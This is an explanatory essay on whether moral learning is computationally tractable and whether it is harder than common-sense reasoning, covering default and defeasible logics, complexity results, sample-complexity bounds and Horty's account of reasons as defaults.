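# Is moral learning a tractable computational problem, and is it harder than common-sense inference?

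## What the question asks

People hold much of what they know as rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly." Anyone who hears that Tweety is a bird will expect Tweety to fly, and will drop the expectation on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. "Keep your promises" works similarly. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at noon ought to be there, unless on the way she finds an injured cyclist who needs driving to hospital. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these two rules are the same kind of thing, whether a mind or a machine can learn the moral rule the way it learns the one about birds, and whether a realistic amount of time and experience would be enough.

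Logicians call a rule of this sort a defeasible rule, or default, meaning that its conclusion holds unless something in the case defeats it. That Tweety is a penguin is a defeater, and so is the cyclist's injury. Inference with defaults is non-monotonic, which means that adding a premise can remove a conclusion already drawn. This never happens in deduction. If every square has four sides and this figure is a square, then it has four sides, whatever else we learn about it. A reasoner using a default draws a conclusion from the facts of a case while watching for defeaters. When two defaults conflict, as the promise and the duty to help do here, the reasoner also needs a priority, an ordering that determines which default takes precedence.

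Learning a default is a different task from drawing inferences with it. The learner starts with cases, such as birds that flew or stayed on the ground, or promises that people kept or broke and how others judged them. From these she has to work out the rule, its defeaters and its priorities accurately enough to handle new cases. A person can use one ability without the other. For example, a clerk with a complete rulebook can draw inferences without learning anything. A small child who has seen pigeons, ducks and one ostrich has learnt something about birds, even if she could not put it into words.

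### Learning the local norms and learning what is right

"Moral learning" can mean learning a community's norms or learning what is right and wrong, and an answer that is true of one may be false of the other. A child who grows up in a slave-owning society might watch whom the adults praise and punish, and by fifteen be able to predict their verdict on any case: that a promise to a free neighbour binds, that a promise to an enslaved man does not, that whoever hides a runaway has done wrong. She makes no mistakes about her community's norms, but she makes terrible ones about right and wrong.

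Descriptive moral learning is learning which norms a person or community accepts, and the child has finished it. Normative moral learning is learning to judge better what is right, which may mean departing from accepted norms. This distinction follows the one in *The Definition of Morality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between two senses of the word "morality". In the descriptive sense, the word refers to codes of conduct that a society, group or individual puts forward, while in the normative sense it refers to a code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An outsider can accept a full description of the slave owners' code without concluding anything about how she should act. But anyone who accepts an account of morality in the normative sense is committed to regarding some behaviour as wrong, perhaps including behaviour that tempts them.

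More evidence of the same kind helps only with the descriptive task. Ten more years among slave owners would make the child's predictions surer but would not help her see what is wrong with their code. The philosopher Peter Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, points out that "learning" is a success term, so anyone who speaks of moral learning needs a standard of success. He tries to supply one without choosing between moral theories, by listing features that most of them share. Moral thinking is impartial, general, consistent and independent of appeals to special authority; it guides thought and action; and it is concerned in its own right with harm and benefit to those whom an act affects. The slave owners' code does badly on impartiality and harm, whatever theory one holds. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*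 (2020), Railton argued that sampling opinion cannot settle what is right, because average moral opinion differs greatly from that of 200 or 300 years ago and people think it has in some ways improved.

Ethical relativists such as Gilbert Harman and Jesse Prinz deny that the normative task has a target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that the actual moralities of societies and individuals are the only moralities there are. On this view, the child has not departed from a universal code, because none exists. In a reply to Railton, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) warns that even very sophisticated learning processes can produce systematically misguided moral intuitions. Yet some people do turn against the code they grew up under. *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development* holds that any theory of moral development has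 to explain this, since children may come to accept the norms that adults impose on them or may challenge and change them.

The descriptive task is more complicated than the example suggests. In a large society, people belong to religious and other groups whose codes conflict with the wider society's, so a learner trying to learn "the norms of the community" has to decide which group's norms to learn.

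### Three ways for a learning problem to be hard

A problem is uncomputable if no procedure, however long it runs, gives the right answer to every instance. Alan Turing's classic example, from 1936, is that no single method can determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever print a particular lie. Only problems with infinitely many instances can be uncomputable. If there were a million possible moral cases, a table of a million verdicts would settle them all, though someone would still have to work out the correct verdicts.

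A problem can be computable and still be impossible to solve in practice because every procedure takes too long. Suppose a woman has made *n* commitments, finds that some pairs of them clash, and wants to keep as many as she can without a clash. She can list the clashes by checking each pair, which takes fewer than *n*² steps, a number that grows polynomially with *n*. She could then find the best selection by trying every one, but this takes about 2ⁿ steps, a number that grows exponentially because each further commitment doubles the number of selections.

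| Commitments (*n*) | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.07 billion | about a second |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | over 36 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | about 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more commitments in the same time. Computer scientists therefore call a problem tractable if some procedure solves it in time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the input. They call the class of yes-or-no problems with such procedures P. *Computational Complexity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this convention as an attempt to distinguish precisely between what one can decide in principle and what one can decide in practice.

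NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time, whether or not one can find it that quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* illustrates this with a jigsaw, which may take a long search to assemble but only a glance to check. If a friend gives the woman a list of twenty commitments that he claims she can keep, she has only 190 pairs to check. Finding such a list may take far longer. When any two commitments may clash for any reason, her problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time solution, but nobody has proved it.

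Small changes to a problem can remove the difficulty altogether. If commitments clash only when their hours overlap, the woman can consider them in order of finishing time and accept each one that does not overlap with the last she accepted. This method is quick and always gives the largest possible number of compatible commitments. Whether a moral problem is hard therefore depends a good deal on how it is stated.

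These classifications concern the worst case, the largest number of steps a procedure needs on any input of a given size. A problem that is intractable in this sense may still be easy on most of the inputs people encounter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*, a common reason for using the worst case anyway is that it often turns out to be the more reliable measure of difficulty, unless one can make fairly specific assumptions. Complexity in this sense is also a property of a whole family of problems of growing size, so it does not apply to a single dilemma, such as the one about the cyclist.

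The remaining kind of difficulty concerns data. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence, and it depends on the hypothesis space, the set of candidate rules among which the learner chooses. Suppose that one of the candidates is correct, that the examples carry correct verdicts, and that they come at random from the same source as the cases the learner will face later. A standard result then states that a learner who picks any candidate that fits all the examples needs at most

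*m* = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

of them, where |H| is the number of candidates, ε the share of later cases she may get wrong, and δ the chance she may take of doing worse than that.

Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether there was a promise or whether someone is hurt. If the learner considers only rules of the form "wrong when these features are present and those absent", she has 3²⁰ candidates, about 3.5 billion, because each feature may be required, excluded or ignored. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, 500 examples are enough for 20 features, and 939 for 40. But if she allows any pattern of verdicts over the cases, the verdict on one case carries no information about another. There are 1,048,576 distinct cases with 20 features, and if all are equally likely she has to see most of them. With 40 features there are about a trillion. So whether learning from examples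 is feasible depends on what the learner can assume beforehand about the shape of the rule.

A learning problem can also need little data but a lot of computing time. Suppose an act is wrong if any of three conditions holds, and each condition is a combination of features. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features, but finding a rule of that form that fits them is NP-hard. Learning theorists found in the 1980s that this difficulty disappears if the learner may express her rule in a different, more permissive form. The formula for the number of examples still assumes correct verdicts, so it doesn't apply to the child in the slave-owning society, who gets her verdicts from slave owners.

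Evidence about moral learning alone cannot settle whether it is harder than common-sense inference, because the question compares the two. In complexity theory, one problem is harder than another when the best procedure for solving it is slower. If working out which facts bear on whether a bird named Tweety flies is intractable in the worst case, then showing that moral judgement is also intractable does not show which is harder.

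### The problem and the procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a mind solves from the procedure it uses. His computational level specifies the problem by stating which output belongs to which input. The algorithmic level specifies the steps from input to output, and the implementation level covers the neurons or circuits that carry out those steps. If one person adds 17 and 25 by carrying digits and another does it by counting beans, they solve the same problem with different algorithms.

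"Moral learning is computational" can be a claim at either of the upper levels. It may mean that what a learner ought to conclude depends in a definite way on what she has experienced, which leaves open how she reaches that conclusion. Or it may mean that people run a particular procedure, such as updating probabilities on evidence or adjusting expectations after reward and punishment. A proof that the problem is intractable, if it holds, applies to every procedure that solves the problem exactly. Someone who believes that humans learn morality well enough can reply that they approximate, or that they solve a narrower problem than the one in the proof.

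Moral philosophers have long used a similar distinction. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates principles into standards, which explain why acts are right, and guides, which help people decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is, but an investor does better to follow "have a diversified portfolio". Utilitarians typically treat the principle of utility as a standard and common-sense maxims as guides.

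It is not always clear which of Marr's levels a moral theory belongs to. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) place their account at the computational level. They define the moral value of a course of action as the sum of welfare over all future moments, with later moments counting for less. A finite agent can only approximate this sum, because she has to limit how many parties and interactions she keeps track of ("breadth") and how many steps ahead she looks ("depth"). On this account, duty-based ethics, consequentialism and virtue ethics are strategies that suit different demands on a limited mind. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for particular moral values. But a follower of Kant would see the duty to keep promises as part of the problem itself, not as a shortcut to long-run welfare, and by defining moral value as welfare, they already assume that she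 is wrong.

### Where the views part

One of several competing positions treats moral rules as defaults of the same kind as "birds fly". *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the philosopher John Horty's version, in which a reason is the premise of a default that leads to an obligation, and priorities settle conflicts between obligations. Railton holds that people acquire moral understanding through the same general learning processes they use to model the physical and social world. Shaun Nichols, whose work *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* summarises, similarly holds that children work out the scope of a rule by statistical reasoning from the cases they observe. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that morality is best understood through general principles, and one form of particularism holds that no finite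 set of principles explains all the moral truths. Others argue that even a complete statement of what morality requires would be no use to a finite agent, because applying it would take more computation than is feasible. Another position is that some moral inferences, such as discovering that two of one's own convictions conflict, do not involve generalising from examples at all.

The defaults view and particularism disagree about whether the list of defeaters and priorities is finite. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, took a position between them. He thought that certain considerations, such as gratitude, always create some obligation, but he saw no use in trying to formulate exceptionless principles about what one ought to do all things considered.

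The dispute about the statistical view is over what corrects the learner. Someone who expects a penguin to fly can see that it stays on the ground. Railton's learner also compares what she expected with what happened, including what other people suffer or gain, which she represents by simulating their point of view. Anyone who doubts that this is enough has to say what else a learner in a slave-owning society could use. One rival answer comes from universal moral grammar, a theory John Mikhail has defended, which holds that every human being is born with a moral system.

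The claims about computational tractability contradict each other, at least in their wording. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which proposes a design for ethical AI systems, asserts that computationally tractable defeasible logic can capture moral reasons. Kanwal and colleagues maintain that eliciting and coordinating many people's perspectives and preferences quickly becomes intractable as the number of people grows. Both could be right, because drawing a conclusion from reasons already listed is a different problem from finding out what an act will do to everyone it affects.

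## How common-sense rules with exceptions work

Logicians have worked on common-sense inference since the 1970s, and their first difficulty was writing down "birds fly". In ordinary logic, "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict each other as soon as there is a single penguin. The rule can be limited to birds that are not penguins, ostriches and so on, but the computer scientist Raymond Reiter showed in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) that nobody could then conclude that Tweety flies without first proving that Tweety is none of the listed exceptions. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot prove that. She needs a rule that lets her conclude that Tweety flies when she has no information to the contrary.

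### Reiter's default logic

Reiter made this permission a rule of inference in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), a report that he published as a journal article in 1980. A default in his logic has three parts. The prerequisite is what the reasoner must already accept. The justification is what must be consistent with everything she accepts, and the consequent is what she may then conclude. "Birds fly" becomes

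bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

which reads: if x is a bird, and nothing she accepts rules out that x flies, conclude that x flies. Logicians call a default normal when its justification and consequent are the same, as they are here.

"Everything she accepts" is unclear because it includes conclusions she has yet to draw. Reiter solved this by first defining the finished set of beliefs, which he called an extension. To test whether a candidate set of beliefs is an extension, we use it only to judge which justifications are consistent. We then start again from the known facts and derive everything that logic and the permitted defaults allow. The candidate is an extension if the result matches it exactly.

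Suppose the only known fact is that Tweety is a bird. The default either contributes its consequent or does not, so there are two candidates to consider:

1. The first candidate contains only "Tweety is a bird". Nothing in it rules out flying, so the default applies and yields "Tweety flies". The result is larger than the candidate, which therefore fails.
2. The second candidate contains "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety flies". Nothing in it rules out flying, the default applies, and the result is the same two beliefs. This is the only extension.

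Now add two facts, that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies. The candidates change:

1. The first candidate contains the facts and what follows from them, including "Tweety does not fly". This contradicts the default's justification, so the default does not apply. Starting again from the facts gives back the same beliefs, and the candidate passes.
2. The second candidate adds "Tweety flies" and so contradicts itself. It also rules out the justification, which means that the default cannot supply "Tweety flies". The candidate fails.

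The reasoner has lost a conclusion by learning more, and she still believes that birds fly.

A simpler test than Reiter's would accept unsupported beliefs. Suppose someone knows only that Tweety is a bird and believes, for no reason, that Tweety does not fly. Her beliefs are consistent, and she has not neglected the default that birds fly, since her own belief blocks it. But her beliefs fail Reiter's test, because she cannot derive "Tweety does not fly" when she starts again from the facts.

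When people withdraw a conclusion, they may also have to withdraw others that depend on it. In Reiter's example, a travel consultant assumes that a client will leave from Palo Alto, plans the whole trip, and then learns that the client is starting from Los Angeles. Only the first leg, and perhaps the last, needs to change. To find those legs without replanning everything, the consultant must have recorded which conclusions depended on which assumption.

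### When two defaults conflict

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. If a reasoner applies the default about Quakers first, she concludes that Nixon was a pacifist, and this blocks the default about Republicans. If she starts with the default about Republicans, she concludes the opposite. The two conclusions belong to different extensions, and both extensions pass Reiter's test. Logicians call the example the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram.

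In 1978 Reiter thought it unacceptable for conclusions to depend on the order in which a reasoner draws them. His later logic allows several extensions and leaves the reasoner to decide how to use them. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007) describes two policies. A credulous reasoner accepts a statement if it belongs to at least one extension. A sceptical reasoner accepts it only if it belongs to all of them, and so draws no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist.

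In other conflicts, one default should clearly take precedence. Suppose "penguins do not fly" is a default, to allow for a rare penguin that does. Then Tweety the penguin falls under two conflicting defaults, as Nixon does, and Reiter's logic again produces two extensions, in one of which Tweety flies. People don't reason this way. Every penguin is a bird but few birds are penguins, so the penguin rule is based on more specific information about Tweety. The principle that the narrower rule takes precedence is called specificity. The narrower rule should override only the conclusions it contradicts, so a reasoner should still conclude that penguins have wings because they are birds.

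Reiter's logic does not include specificity, so anyone who uses it has to add it by hand, either by rewriting the justification of "birds fly" to require that the bird might not be a penguin or by adding a priority between the two defaults. But specificity cannot settle every conflict. Between Quakers and Republicans, neither group is a subclass of the other. Things with broken wings are not a subclass of birds, since bats break their wings too, yet everyone knows which rule takes priority when a bird breaks its wing. In such cases the priority has to come from knowledge of the world. The same is true of the promise and the injured cyclist, because cases where someone needs help are not a subclass of cases where someone has made a promise. So even common sense needs priorities that are not in the rules.

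### What the inference costs

Georg Gottlob and Jonathan Stillman independently showed in 1992 that reasoning in default logic is probably harder than any problem in NP, even in its propositional form, which deals with whole statements and has no variables such as x. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (Thomas and Vollmer, 2010) lists two problems as complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ: deciding whether a set of defaults has any extension, and deciding whether a statement belongs to at least one. The class resembles NP, except that checking the evidence for a "yes" may involve solving NP problems. Deciding whether a statement belongs to every extension is complete for the mirror-image class, Π₂ᵖ. Nobody has proved that these classes go beyond NP, or that NP goes beyond P.

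The difficulty comes from both ordinary logic and the interaction between defaults. In ordinary logic, checking whether a set of complicated statements is consistent is already NP-complete, meaning both in NP and NP-hard. Defaults add to this because a pair of opposed defaults, like those about Nixon, lets the reasoner draw either conclusion, and each further unrelated pair doubles the number of extensions. Other defaults can then rule out particular combinations of conclusions, much as clashes ruled out combinations of commitments in the earlier example. Thomas and Vollmer sketch a proof that deciding whether any combination remains is NP-hard even when every statement is a single fact or its negation, where ordinary logic takes almost no computation. Brewka and colleagues conclude that making default reasoning tractable requires restricting how the defaults interact as well as simplifying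 the statements. They add that in the worst case a reasoner has to examine every default she has, including those with no apparent connection to her question, which is a small instance of what philosophers call the relevance problem.

Default logic becomes uncomputable when it includes variables and unlimited individuals. To apply a default, the reasoner has to establish that something does *not* follow from what she knows, and no procedure can always do that in full first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some".

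One way to restrict the interaction between defaults is to rank them. If all the defaults are ranked in a single order of priority, the reasoner repeatedly applies the highest-ranking one she can and never has to go back and try another combination. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) reports that reasoning in two logics with priorities takes polynomial time under such an order, provided that the underlying statements are simple enough, for example if-then rules that infer one fact from several. When the ranking is only partial, far fewer cases are tractable.

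Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* (2001), went further with a different system, defeasible logic. In its propositional form, the time needed to draw every conclusion grows only in proportion to the length of the rule set. The logic has facts, strict rules without exceptions, defeasible rules, and priorities between particular pairs of conflicting rules. It also has rules that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. Maher's example is that a heavy animal might not be able to fly. If we know only that Ethel is an emu, that emus are birds, and that she is presumably heavy, the logic yields neither "Ethel flies" nor "Ethel does not fly". A broken wing, by contrast, supports the conclusion that a bird does not fly. Philosophers call this kind of exception a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater only removes the support a rule gives its conclusion,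 which is roughly how heaviness works here.

A conclusion stands in this logic if at least one applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is defeated by a stronger rule in its favour. No single supporting rule has to defeat all the opposing ones. Maher gives the example of the platypus, which has fur and is a monotreme, both reasons to call it a mammal, but lays eggs and has a bill, both reasons not to. If being a monotreme outranks laying eggs, and having fur outranks having a bill, then both reasons against are defeated and the platypus is classed as a mammal.

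The algorithm is fast because it never has to guess. Maher first rewrites the priorities and blocking rules as ordinary rules, which lengthens the rule set by no more than a constant factor. The computer then mostly crosses out conditions and rules. Whenever it proves a fact, it crosses that fact off the conditions of every rule that mentions it. Whenever it finds that a fact can't be proved, it crosses out every rule that needs that fact. A rule with no conditions left supports its conclusion, and the conclusion stands once no opposing rules remain. Since the computer crosses out each condition at most once, a rule set twice as long takes about twice the time.

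Defeasible logic gives up some expressive power for this speed. Default logic accepts any logical statement as a fact, including "Tweety is either a penguin or an ostrich", but defeasible logic accepts only simple facts and rules. It also can't reason by cases. Suppose that pacifists are normally active in politics, and that people who reject pacifism normally are too. Nixon is then politically active in both of Reiter's extensions, so even the sceptic accepts that he is. In defeasible logic, the two rules about pacifism cancel out, so neither "pacifist" nor "not a pacifist" can serve as a premise, and nothing follows about Nixon's political activity.

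The linear-time result also does not extend to rules with variables. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) finds that a variant of the logic takes linear time for propositional rules but exponential time for arbitrary ones. A rule about any three people, such as a lender, a borrower and a guarantor, has a billion instances in a town of a thousand. Moral rules about who owes what to whom often have this form, as do common-sense rules about who is standing between whom.

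None of these results depends on what the rules are about. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a linear-time defeasible logic for norms such as a ban on driving through a red light with an exception for safe right turns. The difficulty does depend on the question being asked. *Stable Normative Explanations* (Di Florio, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a law under which a licence permits someone to offer credit but insolvency leads to a ban. A licence justifies offering credit on the facts known today, but learning that the lender is insolvent would overturn that justification. Insolvency justifies the ban whatever other facts emerge. Even in a logic that draws conclusions quickly, deciding whether a justification is safe from all further facts is co-NP-complete. Facts that overturn a justification can be checked quickly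 once someone produces them, but no known method finds them in polynomial time in every case.

The difficulty of common-sense inference therefore ranges from linear time to uncomputable, depending on what the rule language can express and what the reasoner wants to know. Comparing moral rules with rules about birds is fair only if both are written in equally expressive languages.

### Learning the rule and its exceptions

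So far the reasoner has had her rules already. For learning, the simplest useful form is a decision list, an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first one that fits the case decides. Each line is an exception to whatever the lines below it would have concluded:

1. If it has a broken wing, it does not fly.
2. If it is a penguin, it does not fly.
3. If it is a bird, it flies.
4. Otherwise, it does not fly.

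Swapping lines 2 and 3 would make the list classify penguins as able to fly. The list is wrong about bats, but inserting a line that says bats fly, anywhere between the first and last lines, would correct this. A decision list is in effect a set of defaults with a complete order of priority, which makes it quick to use.

Ronald Rivest proved in 1987 that a learner can also find such lists in polynomial time, as long as each condition mentions at most a fixed number of features. The learner looks for a condition for which every matching example has the same verdict. She writes down that condition and verdict as her first line, sets aside the examples it covers, and repeats the search on the rest. If some list of the permitted kind fits all the examples, she can always find a next line until no examples remain. If she finds no other, she can use the first line of that list that fits any remaining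 example. No earlier line applies to the remaining examples, so all those that fit this line must have its verdict.

Limiting the number of features per condition keeps the search short. With 20 yes-or-no features and one feature per condition, there are 41 conditions to try, counting "otherwise". With up to two features per condition, there are 801. For any fixed limit, the number of conditions grows polynomially with the number of features, but without a limit it grows exponentially, and the lists can express any pattern of verdicts.

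The limit also reduces the number of examples a learner needs. By the formula given earlier, with ε and δ at 5 per cent, lists with one feature per condition need about 3,200 examples if there are 20 features and about 7,400 if there are 40. With two features per condition, they need about 109,000 and 523,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a learner may well need fewer, and even half a million is a tiny fraction of the roughly one trillion distinct cases that 40 features allow.

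Like the formula, Rivest's theorem assumes that one of the candidates is correct and that the examples carry correct verdicts. The learner must also have the right features already. A child with no concept of a penguin cannot write line 2. If penguins are rare, a learner can be right about 95 per cent of later cases and still be wrong about every penguin. When one case in a thousand is a penguin, a learner needs about 3,000 examples to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting even one. Missing a rare exception does little harm in predicting which birds fly, but it is more worrying for a rule like "keep your promises", where the learner may keep a promise and leave somebody bleeding by the road.

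In inductive logic programming, by contrast, a computer learns rules in a logical language from positive and negative examples and background knowledge. Gómez and Chesñevar's *Integrating Defeasible Argumentation and Machine Learning Techniques* describes one such system, LELP, which Katsumi Inoue and Yoshimitsu Kudoh presented in 1997. LELP learns a default rule first and then its exceptions. For example, it might generalise from snails, mussels and clams to the rule "molluscs have shells". It then collects the negative examples that this rule gets wrong, such as squid and octopuses, and generalises from them to a second rule, which cancels the default for cephalopods. But the nautilus is a cephalopod with a shell, so the program searches for exceptions to the second rule in the same way, and it can repeat this at each further level.

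The rules that LELP learns distinguish between knowing that an animal has no shell and not knowing that it has one. A default needs this distinction to apply when information is missing. The rules can also describe relations between individuals, such as who lent what to whom, whereas Rivest's decision lists use only a fixed set of features. But this makes the hypothesis space far larger, and Rivest's guarantee does not extend to it. Gómez and Chesñevar report that Guido Governatori and Andrew Stranieri have also looked into extracting defeasible rules for legal decisions from databases.

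### Exceptions that nobody can list

Turning the key starts the car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, a potato is blocking the exhaust pipe, or a thief has taken the engine. However long the list gets, anyone can add another exception. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, called this the qualification problem, and it affects most of the rules people live by. Brewka and colleagues make the same point about the rule "professors teach". They add that even a complete list of exceptions would help little, because we seldom know enough about a particular professor to rule them all out.

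McCarthy's answer was a principle he called circumscription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes it as presuming that a situation contains as few abnormalities as one's knowledge allows. The driver turns the key without checking the exhaust for potatoes, just as Reiter's reasoner concludes that Tweety flies without proving that Tweety is not an ostrich.

This presumption saves her from checking the exceptions, but she still has to recognise one when she meets it. A driver who opens the bonnet and finds no engine knows at once that the car will not start. She has probably never learnt a rule about missing engines, and no decision list drawn from her past experience would contain one, but she can work it out from what an engine does. A modest understanding of how cars work lets her recognise exceptions she could never have listed in advance, so an endless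 list of exceptions does not imply that she had an endless amount to learn.

"Keep your promises" has endless exceptions, but that alone doesn't show that morality is harder to learn than common sense, since people learn about cars even though rules about them have endless exceptions too. Someone who thinks morality is messier has to find another difference. She might argue that a modest understanding of engines lets a driver work out when turning the key won't start the car, but no modest understanding of why promises matter would let a person work out when to break one. Or she might point out that a driver who is wrong about her car finds out when it doesn't start, while a person who is wrong about a promise may get no such feedback.

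## The view that moral rules are defaults of the same kind

John Horty argues that the same steps lead from a rule to a conclusion about a particular case whether the rule is "keep your promises" or "birds fly," so moral rules don't need a logic of their own. He presented this account in an article, *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and developed it in a book of the same title (2012). When a default applies to a case, its premise is a reason for belief or for action. For example, the fact that Tweety is a bird is a reason to believe that Tweety flies, and a woman's promise to come to lunch is a reason for her to come.

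The main argument for this view is that reasons for belief and reasons for action interact in the same ways. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) gives examples from both domains, and all the examples below come from it except the one about the threat.

| How the reasons interact | Reasons for belief | Reasons for action |
|---|---|---|
| One reason outweighs another | Tweety is a bird, but also a penguin | A man promised to meet Emma for lunch, but his friend is drowning in a canal |
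| A fact cancels a reason without supporting the opposite | Eric reports that Tweety is a bird, but Eric is bad at recognising birds | A man promised to meet Emma, but only because she threatened him |
| Two reasons are too different to compare | A poll favours one candidate, while an experienced local politician predicts that the other will win | Jean-Paul Sartre's student could join the Free French or stay and care for his mother |
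| Two reasons are equally strong | Two equally reliable friends, who are lunching together, send simultaneous texts naming different restaurants | A man has promised a private dinner tonight to each of two identical twins |

Nair and Horty admit that convincing examples of incomparable or equal reasons are harder to find for belief than for action. They also leave open whether reasons for belief and reasons for action are fundamentally the same. The defaults view requires only the weaker claim that both follow the same logic.

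Nair and Horty think many moral philosophers oversimplify conflicts when they compare reasons to weights on a scale, with the heavier side winning. Eric's poor eye for birds stops his report from counting, but it isn't a reason to think Tweety is not a bird. And before someone can weigh lunch against a rescue, he has to work out whether he could do both, which may take reasoning about how quickly he could get from the canal to the restaurant.

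Ordinary logic does no better. Nair and Horty show that two seemingly harmless principles cause trouble when obligations conflict. The first is that anyone who ought to do something ought to do whatever it entails. The second is that anyone who ought to do each of two compatible things ought to do both. Suppose a man ought to meet Sam for a drink, because he promised Sam, and ought not to meet him, because he promised Melissa.

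1. Meeting Sam entails "meeting Sam or throwing him into a canal", so the man ought to do one or the other.
2. He could do that without meeting Sam, so he ought to do one or the other and also not meet Sam.
3. The only way to do this is to throw Sam into a canal, so he ought to throw Sam into a canal.

Default logic blocks the argument by keeping conflicting conclusions in separate sets, as it does with the two conclusions about Nixon's pacifism. In one set the man meets Sam and in the other he does not, and neither set implies that he must throw anyone into a canal.

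### A promise and a drowning child

Suppose that a woman has promised to meet Emma for lunch and on the way passes a child drowning in a canal. She cannot both rescue the child and get to lunch. Two defaults bear on her case:

- promised to meet Emma → meet Emma
- child drowning → rescue the child

The rescue default has the higher priority. Horty calls any selection from the available defaults a scenario. A scenario may contain both of these defaults, one of them, or neither, and the task is to find which scenario a good reasoner would accept. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, restate his test using four terms:

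- A default is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the defaults in the scenario.
- A default is *conflicted* if those same facts and conclusions imply that its own conclusion is false.
- A default is *defeated* if some triggered default has a higher priority and a conclusion that, given the facts, rules out its own.
- A default is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

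A scenario passes if it contains all the binding defaults and no others. (Horty's full definition also excludes defaults that support only each other in a circle, but there are none here.) Both of the woman's defaults are triggered in every scenario, because she made the promise and the child is drowning. The rest of the test goes as follows.

| Scenario | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Passes? |
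|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither default | None | Promise | Rescue | No |
| Promise only | Rescue | Promise | None | No |
| Rescue only | Promise | Promise | Rescue | Yes |
| Both defaults | Both | Promise | None | No |

Only the scenario with the rescue default passes, so she ought to rescue the child. If no child were drowning, only the promise default would be triggered, and she ought to go to lunch. The calculation for Tweety is identical. If we replace "promise" with "bird" and "rescue" with "penguin", and treat "penguins do not fly" as the higher-priority default, every entry in the table is still correct.

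Without a priority between the defaults, "promise only" and "rescue only" would both pass. Horty describes two ways to interpret this. On the conflict account, the woman ought to go to lunch and also ought to rescue the child, so she will fail to meet one obligation whatever she does. On the disjunctive account, she ought to do one or the other. The first corresponds to credulous reasoning about Nixon and the second to sceptical reasoning.

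### When a threat lies behind the promise

Now suppose that the woman made her promise only because Emma threatened to publish her medical records. The threat does not oblige her to stay away from lunch, but it removes her obligation to go. To represent this, Horty allows one default to take another out of consideration, and he adds to the definition of "triggered" that a default is not triggered if the scenario takes it out of consideration. The woman's new default is:

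- promised because of a threat → disregard the promise default

If no child is drowning, the only scenario that passes contains the threat default alone. Adding the promise default makes the scenario fail, because the threat default prevents the promise default from being triggered. The threat is an undercutting defeater, so the woman has no obligation either to go to lunch or to stay away. If she had instead made a more important promise to spend the day at home, that promise would be a rebutting defeater, and she would have an obligation to stay away.

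If the child is drowning too, the only scenario that passes contains the rescue default and the threat default. The woman ought to rescue the child, as before, but her promise to Emma is now no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by something more important.

Undercutting can go on for several steps. In one of Nair and Horty's examples, Rachael's statement that Eric is unreliable cancels his report about Tweety, and Susan's statement that Rachael is unreliable restores it. Similarly, if the woman had known all along that Emma's threat was a joke, the threat default would not apply and the promise would still bind her.

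### What a new exception means

Other philosophers agree with Horty that moral principles survive their exceptions but disagree about what an exception is. To see the disagreement, suppose someone has learnt in everyday life to keep her promises and then plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players promise each other support and often break their word. Breaking a promise in the game is not wrong, but nobody has taught her that.

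Once she knows about this exception, she can represent it in Horty's logic by adding a default that excludes promises made as moves in a game. But nothing in her existing defaults would lead her to expect the exception.

Richard Holton builds the exceptions into the principle itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, "lying is wrong" means that if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. "That's it" means that no other moral principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Holton's account therefore predicts that every new exception comes from another principle. The exception for lying in the game Diplomacy might come from the principle that people who have all agreed to play a game may treat each other in any way its rules allow.

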